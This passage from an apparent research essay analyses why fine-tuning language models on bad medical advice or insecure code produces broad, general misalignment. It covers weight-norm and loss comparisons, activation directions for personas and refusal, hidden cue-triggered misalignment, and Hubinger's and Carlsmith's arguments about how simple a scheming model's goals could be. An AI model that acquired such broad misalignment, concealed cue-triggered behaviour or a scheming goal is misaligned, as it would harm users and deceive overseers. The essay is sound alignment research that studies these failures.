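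The narrow solution typically reached its lowest loss at a larger norm than the general solution did. Even when each solution was at its own best norm, the general one had the lower loss. This was true for the steering vector and both adapters.

These two results are enough to compare the solutions at equal loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat model starts with a loss of 3.0, the narrow solution reaches 2.0 at a norm of 5, and the general solution reaches 1.8 at a norm of 4. Scaling the general solution from 0 up to a norm of 4 changes the loss continuously from 3.0 to 1.8, so the loss must equal 2.0 at some norm below 4. At that norm, the scaled-down general solution fits the medical examples as well as the best narrow one, with a smaller norm.

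The general solution also changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. The researchers suggest that misalignment may lie in a direction that is unusually effective at changing downstream computation. A large, heavily used feature would behave this way.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, similarly reports that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the weight directions that misaligned models had moved in as along random ones. A small step in those directions therefore changes the loss by an unusually large amount.

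In adapters, BA is a product of two matrices, so weight decay acts on it as a nuclear-norm penalty. With 32 signals, this could change which solution has the smaller penalty if the two solutions divide their strength differently, but it cannot do so with a single signal.

### Noise and the way back

Turner and colleagues also tested how well each solution withstood noise. They replaced a learned change x with

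x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this turns the learned change without altering its norm. At ε = 0.6, for example, it keeps 80% of the original change and fills in the rest with noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's in all three setups.

In a final test, the researchers started from a narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters went back to the general solution. When the researchers added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, it eventually became narrow. They did not find this surprising, since the penalty pushes strongly toward the narrow solution.

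The results depend somewhat on which layers have adapters. Soligo reports similar results with adapters in every layer, although the researchers did not test noise in separate layers of those models. A single adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 could produce a narrow solution without any penalty, but the model rarely gave bad medical advice.

### The general solution also fits better

The general solution needs less norm for the same fit, but its loss was also lower, so the smaller norm may not be why training settled on it. If training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared norm of the change, both terms favour the general solution, and the loss alone would be enough to favour it. In the invented example, the squared norm is 16 for the general solution and 25 for the other. With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.0001, the general solution's penalty is lower by 0.0009, while its loss is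 lower by 0.2, which is more than two hundred times as much.

Ordinary weight decay has even less effect in a short run. A typical experiment of this kind takes about 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Over that run, a weight decay of 0.1 would by itself shrink a weight by 0.03%.

The return to the general solution has the same weakness as evidence. Without the KL penalty, the model could reach a lower loss nearby, and gradient descent reduces loss whatever the norms are. The return suggests that the narrow solution was not a minimum of the training loss at all, since small training steps would have left the model at a minimum. By contrast, both circuits in the grokking experiments by Varma and colleagues fitted the data, so weight decay could determine which one the model used.

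A commenter on the post raised a related problem. The narrow model was trained on a different objective, which added a KL penalty, and there is no reason to expect that penalty to improve the fit to the medical examples. The penalty also doesn't select for the narrow solution with the smallest norm. Another narrow solution might have a smaller norm, a lower loss or both, in which case the gap between the curves would partly reflect how the narrow model was trained.

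Even without weight decay, fine-tuning could still tend toward the small-norm solution. The gradient on a weight that reads a feature is proportional to the size of that feature. If one feature is ten times as large as another and equally useful, its weight starts to grow ten times as fast under plain gradient descent. Training would then reach the low-norm solution because it is the quickest to learn.

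Nadaf looked for such a head start in the first training step. A step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly harder than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. Weight decay cannot explain a difference that exists before training has changed anything. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and a step on harmless chat data pushed the model in the same direction more strongly than insecure code did. Early slopes may help to explain the general solution, but this result is weak evidence that they do.

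### What an imperfect condition costs

The general solution surprisingly fits the medical examples better, even though a model that is bad at everything has no obvious advantage at giving bad medical advice. In the post's discussion, one author suggested that the narrow model fits them less well because its "if medical" condition is imperfect.

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. This punishes confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model does better on 95% of the examples, where it gives a probability of 0.55, but on the other 5% it fails to recognise the question as medical and gives only 0.01:

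0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.80

The narrow model has a lower loss on almost every example but a higher average loss. With these numbers, the general model has the lower average loss once the condition fails on about 2.4% of the examples.

Another commenter asked why the condition would ever fail, since models are very good at telling whether a text is about medicine. When in doubt, a model could treat the question as medical, and that would not make it say anything terrible about unrelated subjects.

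A third participant replied that the condition need not fail outright. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that gives only 95% probability to medical has to mix its bad-advice and normal predictions, weighted 95% to 5%. In the example above, this lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4755, which raises the loss by about 0.05. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this extra loss. If this is right, a narrow model should give its bad advice a lower probability when a question is less clearly medical. This would be easy to check, but the post doesn't report it.

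This is a plausible account of the loss gap, and it makes fit harder to separate from norm. A sharper condition needs larger weights, because the network has to turn a small difference between medical and dental questions into a large difference in behaviour. A narrow model can therefore reduce its loss by increasing its norm, but its condition will be blurred if the norm stays small. The same limitation could show up as a higher loss or a higher norm, depending on how long training continues and how strong the weight decay is.

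There is some independent evidence that conditions are harder to learn than behaviours. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), researchers trained models to perform an action when certain cues were present, while limiting how much training could adapt the model. Even on small budgets, the models learned the action and applied it to new cases. But they also performed it when the cues were absent, and on those tests their accuracy was 0%. It rose to 94.7% on a larger budget. (Whether a scheming goal needs an expensive condition of this kind is a separate matter, since its condition would be different.)

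One commenter offered a simpler explanation. GPT-4o wrote the bad medical advice in response to a short instruction to be subtly harmful, so a short description of a character may be the best summary of the data. Another objected that treating "be misaligned" as a single option already assumes what needs explaining, which is why bad medical advice and bad political opinions are grouped together inside the model. Norm cost can explain why a goal would use a shared feature that already exists, but not why pretraining built that feature.

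### Searching for another solution

If a good narrow solution exists, a different way of training might find it without a KL penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles. They looked for a pair of runs in which one had both the lower training loss and the better alignment score on other questions.

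The largest such gap was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, measured with only 24 test questions. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful requests. In most of the experiments across models and datasets, lower training loss simply went with more misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all cause general misalignment. They tried the schedules on only one dataset and one model, and a schedule is a weak tool for reaching a solution that training leaves as soon as nothing holds it there. The search found no alternative, but because it didn't vary the strength of weight decay, it can't show that norm was the reason.

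Very small datasets sometimes lead to a narrow solution. Turner and colleagues got narrowly misaligned models by training repeatedly on about four different examples with a rank-1 adapter, or 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter. This loosely resembles the return to memorising that Varma and colleagues found on small datasets. However, Turner and colleagues' models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all of their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

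Nadaf instead blocked the shared, general solution by removing a small set of directions in the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. These directions distinguish reckless from cautious speakers. General misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model did not learn the narrow behaviour either. If a narrow solution had been almost as easy to reach, training should have found it once the general one was blocked.

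### A penalty on distance

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, came closest to testing norm itself. They fine-tuned every weight of the open model Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. This produced almost no general misalignment, unlike training low-rank adapters on the same data. They suspected that full fine-tuning had room to build a dedicated circuit for insecure code, while an adapter had to reuse the existing persona.

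Penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights did not push full fine-tuning back towards the persona. As the penalty's strength rose from 0 to 0.01, general misalignment went from one answer in 800 to nine, about the same rate as after training on good medical advice, and the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%. The penalty prevented the model from learning the task rather than changing how the model learned it.

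This counts against a simple version of the norm account, in which a tighter limit on distance is enough to bring out the shared solution. Drake and Eberstadt point out that the test could show only whether the penalty produces general misalignment, not whether it would preserve or remove it, because there was none to begin with. They also ran the test only once for each penalty strength, and only on insecure code. On bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the same model gave about 22% general misalignment, so freedom to change every weight does not always lead to a narrow solution.

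Their limited-capacity explanation is in dispute. Drake and Eberstadt found that general misalignment fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% at rank 64. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found that misalignment peaked at around rank 50, although the rates were only about 2% and most of the effect came from two questions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) instead reported that misalignment rose steadily from rank 4 to rank 128, and that full fine-tuning on harmful datasets gave rates of 17% to 37%. Differences in datasets and models may explain some of the disagreement, but rank clearly does not have one consistent effect.

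### How solid is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round produced general misalignment, as expected. Just 40 examples of good advice then seemed to undo most of it, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice.

The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is real but brittle, and that superficial properties of the data can distort experiments on it.

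Answer length can't easily explain the loss gap between the narrow and general solutions, because both were scored on the same medical answers. Length is a greater risk in experiments that mix in good advice to discourage the general solution. If the good answers are longer, the model could learn to be harmful only in short answers, which nobody intended.

The rates of misalignment also shift substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A model that scores 0% may still be generally misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that after interventions that seem to remove general misalignment, it can still appear when the context contains certain cues. Scaling up the learned change, as Turner and colleagues did, is a useful check for hidden misalignment, but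 it does not test whether such cues trigger it.

### The experiment still needed

To isolate the effect of norm, researchers would need a narrow and a general solution with equal training loss. They could mix good advice on other subjects into the medical data, with matched answer lengths. This raises the general solution's loss and barely changes the narrow one's, so the two losses should be equal at some proportion. The dilution trials suggest that it may be hard to reach that proportion and still have the model learn the medical task, so researchers might need more medical examples.

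The researchers would then train many models from different random starts, at several strengths of weight decay including zero, and count how many reach each solution. If norm determines which solution a model reaches, the share of general solutions should rise as weight decay gets stronger. If the share stays the same, something else is responsible, such as learning speed or resistance to noise.

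The norm account also predicts the value of λ above which the general solution should have the lower total. Suppose the narrow solution's loss is lower by 0.001, and the squared norms are again 25 for the narrow solution and 16 for the general one. The general solution should then have the lower total once λ exceeds 0.001/9, or about 0.00011. A change in the count near that value would be much stronger evidence for the account than a general trend.

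This would need far more weight decay than usual. Even with a thousand times more weight decay, the 300-step run described above would shrink an unused weight by only about a quarter. An easier first step would be to repeat Drake and Eberstadt's distance-penalty experiment with bad medical advice, where full fine-tuning does produce general misalignment, and to compare models that give equally bad medical advice.

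## Are learned dispositions stored in a few directions or spread widely?

On the norm account, a goal that uses redundant features should consist of many small contributions, while a goal with strong, widespread influence should have a dedicated circuit. Researchers who look inside fine-tuned models often find that a single direction in the model's activations can produce a new disposition, meaning a lasting tendency such as recklessness or sarcasm. This finding is weaker evidence for a dedicated circuit than it seems.

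### One direction can have many sources

At each position in a text, a language model's residual stream holds a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. To find a direction for misalignment, researchers typically average a model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers, then subtract one average from the other. This always yields one direction, however the model stores the disposition. Researchers learn more by adding the direction to the activations, which is called steering, to see whether the behaviour appears, or by removing the direction to see whether the behaviour stops.

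Even if both tests succeed, they don't show which weights produce the direction. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector of length 1 to the residual stream. If one layer adds the whole vector, the squares of the new weights sum to 1. If 40 layers each add a fortieth of it, the squares sum to 40 × (1/40)² = 0.025. So weight decay favours many small weight changes even when the result is a single direction.

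### Counting effective contributions

The effective number of contributions measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. For contributions c it is

N = (Σ|c|)² / Σc²

| Contributions | Σ\|c\| | Σc² | N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten of 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 10 |
| One of 0.5, ten of 0.05 | 1 | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| One of 0.91, nine of 0.01 | 1 | 0.829 | 1.2 |

Reading k redundant features equally has a norm cost of g²/(kG). If the readings are unequal, N takes the place of k.

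The answer depends on which parts one counts. If 40 layers together write a single vector, N is 40 when counting layers and 1 when counting directions. Most of the evidence for compact storage comes from counting directions.

### Evidence for a few directions

Work on persona vectors in 2025 found that directions in a model's activations can control its character traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to map 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, in three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model answer 240 questions in each role and averaged its activations over the answers to get a vector for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. In one model, the main directions were nearly the same before it was trained as an assistant, so they probably came from pretraining.

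Smaller sets of personas give similar results. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports effective ranks of 1.85 to 3.74 for sets of eight persona vectors. Effective rank is closely related to N and would equal 8 if all eight directions mattered equally. According to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the traits represented in a model with 7 billion weights also vary mainly along two axes, one social and one intellectual.

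These results show that different personas have much in common, but not how many weights it takes to make a model adopt one.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how fine-tuning on bad advice changed GPT-4o's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering against it made the misaligned models behave better.

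The search favoured strong individual features, so finding only ten out of 2.1 million doesn't show that the disposition is compact. The search could have missed a disposition that consisted of thousands of tiny changes. The ten features also had different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

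### Fine-tuning as a constant push

The strongest evidence for compact storage comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where a model has to infer something its training data never states. In one, the model learned to choose risky options and then had to recognise that it was a risk-taker. In another, it learned the distances from an unnamed city to other cities and then had to identify the unnamed city.

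The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter in a single layer, so its output could have varied along up to 64 independent directions. They recorded what it added to the model's activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage. Almost all of the 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter had in effect learned to add a single vector. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better on these tasks.

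A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Adding a vector at the last position, whether or not the trigger was there, was enough to produce this behaviour on new examples of the same kind. The researchers suggest that the vector changes the model's attention so that it picks up the trigger when present. If so, some conditions need no new unit, because existing attention layers can detect them.

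Steering vectors can also bring out more complex skills. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. Low-rank adapters closed most of the remaining gaps. This makes sense if the models could already reason this way and the vectors only elicited that ability.

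However, the direction of the push is not unique. When Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained a steering vector from different random starts, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. This is a problem for the idea that training finds the smallest norm. Suppose five vectors of length 1 are at right angles and have the same effect. If effects add linearly, their average also has that effect, but its squared length is only 0.2. So either the effects do not add linearly, or training stopped at a norm well above the smallest one.

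### Which parts of the network write the direction?

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced a misalignment direction back to attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion weights, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards that copy's misalignment direction.

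Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misalignment, while restoring random heads from the same layers did much less:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

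A small set of heads therefore matters a lot but is not the whole mechanism. When Haseeb and Tahir instead inserted the five heads' outputs into the original model, the model moved about 22% as far towards the misalignment direction as the medical copy had, and about half as far as the other two copies had. If the heads' contributions were all positive and added up, this would put the effective number of heads at no more than about 90 for the medical copy and 20 for the others.

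These five heads already existed in the original model, so they are not a dedicated goal circuit. A head's output can change because its inputs from earlier layers change, so the five heads may partly pass on changes made elsewhere. The behavioural test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

Nadaf's experiments show more directly that a few directions can depend on many weights. Removing persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented general misalignment, but removing the same directions from the weight updates made no difference (26.6% misalignment compared with 26.7%). Three methods of editing the weights after training also failed to remove the disposition. In the clearest case, about 97% of the activation pattern re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared, as one would expect if other weights could still write to them.

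The weights also show some concentration. Nadaf found sharp curvature along the weight directions of misaligned models, and it came mostly from a few of the eight directions he measured. The participation ratio, which applies the formula for N to the curvatures, was 3.55, compared with 7.12 for eight random directions. However, the curvatures do not measure how much each direction contributes to misalignment.

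### Do different datasets lead to the same direction?

Earlier work found that models misaligned by different datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that those datasets all consisted of requests for advice. They repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats, including insecure code and a set of unpopular tastes in music and art. They also rewrote some of the advice as computer programs while keeping its content.

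| Model family | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---:|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

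Suppose two directions of equal length are each the sum of a shared part and a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles to one another. Their cosine similarity is then the fraction of the squared length that comes from the shared part. On this reading, the directions for medical and financial advice share about three quarters of their squared length. The direction for medical advice rewritten as code shares less than half with the original, and the directions for medical advice and insecure code share almost nothing.

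Li and colleagues also removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. This increase may be surprising, since the two directions are almost at right angles. The code direction may have been suppressing misalignment in the medical model, or its removal may have disrupted something else. This was a single test at one layer, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction controls misalignment in every model.

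The disposition also varied in strength between questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, misalignment tended to fall as questions became less similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A constant push toward misalignment could produce this pattern if it affected some questions more than others. But when Li and colleagues instead told models to act evil, the correlation varied widely between models and averaged close to zero. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on a general evil persona.

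*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with other datasets. The misalignment directions were specific to each domain, with no single "evilness" vector.

Nadaf, however, found substantial sharing between code and advice. He compared identical responses after prompts describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. For each of four domains, he kept the four directions that best captured the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Every pair that included code overlapped by at least 0.479.

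The two findings may be compatible. Nadaf's method cancels out format because both readings use identical text, while Li and colleagues' directions may include differences in style as well as in values. Nadaf also studied the model before fine-tuning. Even if a model contains a shared contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, fine-tuning on code may rely mostly on something else.

Studies of refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, give similarly mixed results. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along any of them made the models refuse more often,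 and the choice of direction mainly affected how the models phrased the refusal. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that any direction in a cone of up to five dimensions can control refusal in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models it tested. A cone is the set of all positive mixtures of some basic directions. Finding one direction that controls refusal therefore does not rule out others.

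### Does narrow training make storage look compact?

Many of these experiments fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of one kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, trained for example on false facts, bad advice or a secret word. The average difference between their activations and those of the original models revealed the training topic, even at the start of unrelated web texts. Steering with this difference produced text resembling the training data.

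Removing the difference made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the difference, although it sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to learn. A constant push is an easy solution when every example requires the same behaviour. Developers train real assistants on much more varied data, so their dispositions may be spread more widely.

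The training method can also make a disposition harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tried to recover harmless quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into 19 models. They used the logit lens, a tool that translates activations directly into likely next words. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A behaviour may therefore appear to be stored less simply in a model that training has damaged.

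### Goals in trained agents

Most of this evidence concerns traits, styles and short-term behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace also examined 80 models with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Such a rule is closer to a hidden objective, but the tests measured how well an investigator could work it out, not how many features or weights stored it.

An older study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), looked directly at a goal that an agent had learned in training. The agent was a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

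About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a grid of activations, tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11% of cases.

The channels were highly redundant. Changing a single activation in one channel could send the network to a different part of the maze. Editing one channel scored an average of 0.647 on a measure of how readily the network headed for a chosen square, while editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese worked even better, so the researchers must have missed other circuits. They describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

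This resembles a diffuse goal that reads several duplicate features, but the position of the cheese is a fact about the maze, so it belongs to the world model. The cheese is a goal because of how later layers use that fact. Mini and colleagues showed that later layers use it but did not measure how many weights this takes.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) studied a language model with about 20 billion weights as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a two-layer probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. They conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. If the goal's position is encoded this way, a single layer of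 weights could not read it, and using it would require at least one new unit.

The comparison is not quite fair to the linear probe, though. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and had to predict what was there. Recognising the goal meant checking whether those coordinates matched the position encoded in the activations. A linear probe is poorly suited to this, even if the goal's coordinates can be read linearly from the activations. A better test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates from the activations alone.

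Arghal and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once. The information was therefore available in many places, as it would be for a diffuse goal. However, the model got its goal from the prompt, as any model that follows instructions must be able to do, whereas a long-term goal learned in training would have to be stored in the weights.

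## Is a complicated concept more expensive to aim at than a simple one?

Aiming at a complicated concept need not take more weight norm than aiming at a simple one. The amount depends on how strongly the network already represents the concept and how much it already uses it, not on how long the concept's definition would be. But trained networks tend to represent complicated concepts more weakly, so aiming at them still tends to take somewhat more.

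### Hubinger's three parts

The idea that complicated goals are at a disadvantage draws heavily on Hubinger's 2022 talk on deceptive alignment. Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure for achieving things, and a goal. The model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of these three parts. He assumes that training is demanding enough that every successful candidate model has to model the world, including what the developers want. The first two parts are then about the same for all candidates, and only the goal differs.

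He illustrates the possible goals with people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has God's own values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. A model like Jesus contains a full specification of the developers' goal. A model like Luther contains only a pointer, which is a reference to a concept already in its world model. A model like Pascal is a schemer, and it can have any long-term goal.

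Hubinger compares a pointer to a duckling's attachment to its mother. The duckling has no built-in idea of a mother and follows the first thing it sees. That rule is much shorter than a full description of a mother duck, but it picks out the wrong target if the duckling sees a human first. A pointer therefore has to be complicated enough to pick out the right target in every situation that training covers.

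On this analysis, a more complicated training objective makes the full specification longer, and usually the pointer too, but doesn't affect the schemer's goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models, measuring a goal by the length of its description given a good world model. By this measure, predicting the next word is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, while satisfying human preferences could take many bits just to describe where those preferences are in the world model.

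### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith replies that the savings are probably tiny. His first estimate is a limit on what it takes to represent a concept like honesty at all. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this kind and has at least 10,000 such concepts. The average concept then takes at most

0.01 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters

If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, it would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

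The schemer would not save even that much, because it has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to do well in training, just as the other candidates do. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra parameters it takes to make a concept the model already has guide its behaviour, a step Carlsmith calls repurposing. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once the model represents both concepts, it is not obvious that aiming at wabi-sabi takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

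Pointers could still differ in length. If the model stored its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at number 15 and wabi-sabi at number 125,355, wabi-sabi's number would take more bits to write. Many different goals can motivate scheming, so at least one might be near the top of the list, while the developers' goal could be much further down. Carlsmith considers this the strongest form of the simplicity argument for expecting schemers.

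His second estimate limits the size of this advantage. Suppose the list has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), so a 50-bit number can identify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest goal that does well in training without scheming has a pointer of about average length, that goal needs at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Even 50 is a high estimate, since such a model could hardly store a thousand times as many concepts as it has parameters. With a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough.

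### Position has no norm cost

Both estimates count parameters, but the squared norm sums the squares of their values. A separate copy of a million-parameter concept would have a squared norm of 100 if every weight were 0.01, but only 1 if every weight were 0.001. A goal that reads the existing feature doesn't need a copy. With an existing use of G = 10 and a gain of 1, it adds 0.10 to the squared norm, however many parameters compute the feature.

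Nothing in the norm corresponds to the 50 bits. Suppose a layer has a million units, and unit 15 represents pleasure while unit 125,355 represents wabi-sabi. If we swap the two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Its squared norm doesn't change either, because the sum contains the same numbers in a different order. A goal that reads wabi-sabi now reads it from unit 15, and adds exactly as much to the norm as before. So the amount a goal adds to the norm can't depend on its concept's position in the list.

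The address specifies which weight is nonzero. Identifying one weight out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a written description of the network has to include those bits. The squared norm includes only the square of the weight's value.

Musat's theorem relates the norm to K / log₂K instead of to the program length K because the norm doesn't count the information in the positions of the nonzero weights. Each weight in his networks can hold only a fixed amount of information, so most of the program is in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. With N nonzero weights, locating each one takes about log₂N bits.

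Features in language models are usually directions across the whole residual stream, so reading one takes a weight for every dimension. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a reading that adds 0.10 to the squared weight norm has weights of about 0.005 each. 4,096 weights is far more than 50 parameters, but a simple concept like pleasure takes as many as a complicated one like wabi-sabi.

### What makes a concept expensive to read

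Depending on existing use, redundancy and gain, a goal that needs wabi-sabi could cost as much as one that needs pleasure, or several times more:

| How the network represents the concept | Norm cost |
|---|---:|
| Pleasure: one feature with G = 10 | 0.10 |
| Wabi-sabi: one feature with G = 10 | 0.10 |
| Wabi-sabi: the same, but with half the signal, so the goal needs a gain of 2 | 0.40 |
| Wabi-sabi: one feature with G = 1 | 0.83 |
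| Wabi-sabi: ten redundant features with G = 1 each | 0.10 |

So wabi-sabi takes more weight norm to aim at only if its features are weaker or less used. Some evidence suggests that complicated features are weaker. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

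A feature's share of the variance is proportional to the squared distance between the average activations when it is on and when it is off. A feature with a tenth of the variance therefore has a signal about 3.2 times weaker. A new reader along the line between those averages needs a weight about 3.2 times as large to produce the same response, and so ten times the squared norm. Each feature had exactly one output, so the number of uses cannot explain the tenfold gap in variance.

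Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. Another part arose because networks can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which can spread its signal over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, though some of this is automatic, because a feature that is nearly always off varies less.

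Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were good predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature, which the networks represented more strongly. The norm account predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that gradient descent learns faster from a stronger signal.

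Factors other than complexity also influence a feature's strength, and the bias was sometimes towards the harder feature. Image networks with skip connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though they learned colour faster. Some small networks trained with dropout and the optimiser Adam also had a slight bias towards the hard feature.

### Why "maximise hydrogen" may be expensive

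Carlsmith tests the simplicity argument with the example of a model that wants to maximise hydrogen. Hydrogen is the simplest element, so this goal might have a very short description for a model with a detailed understanding of physics. If training strongly favoured the simplest possible long-term goal, it could produce this one even if the training was all about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. He suggests that concepts prominent in training might be easier to repurpose "for some reason", and notes that "threat" probably seems simpler than "hydrogen" to humans because threats mattered more in our evolution.

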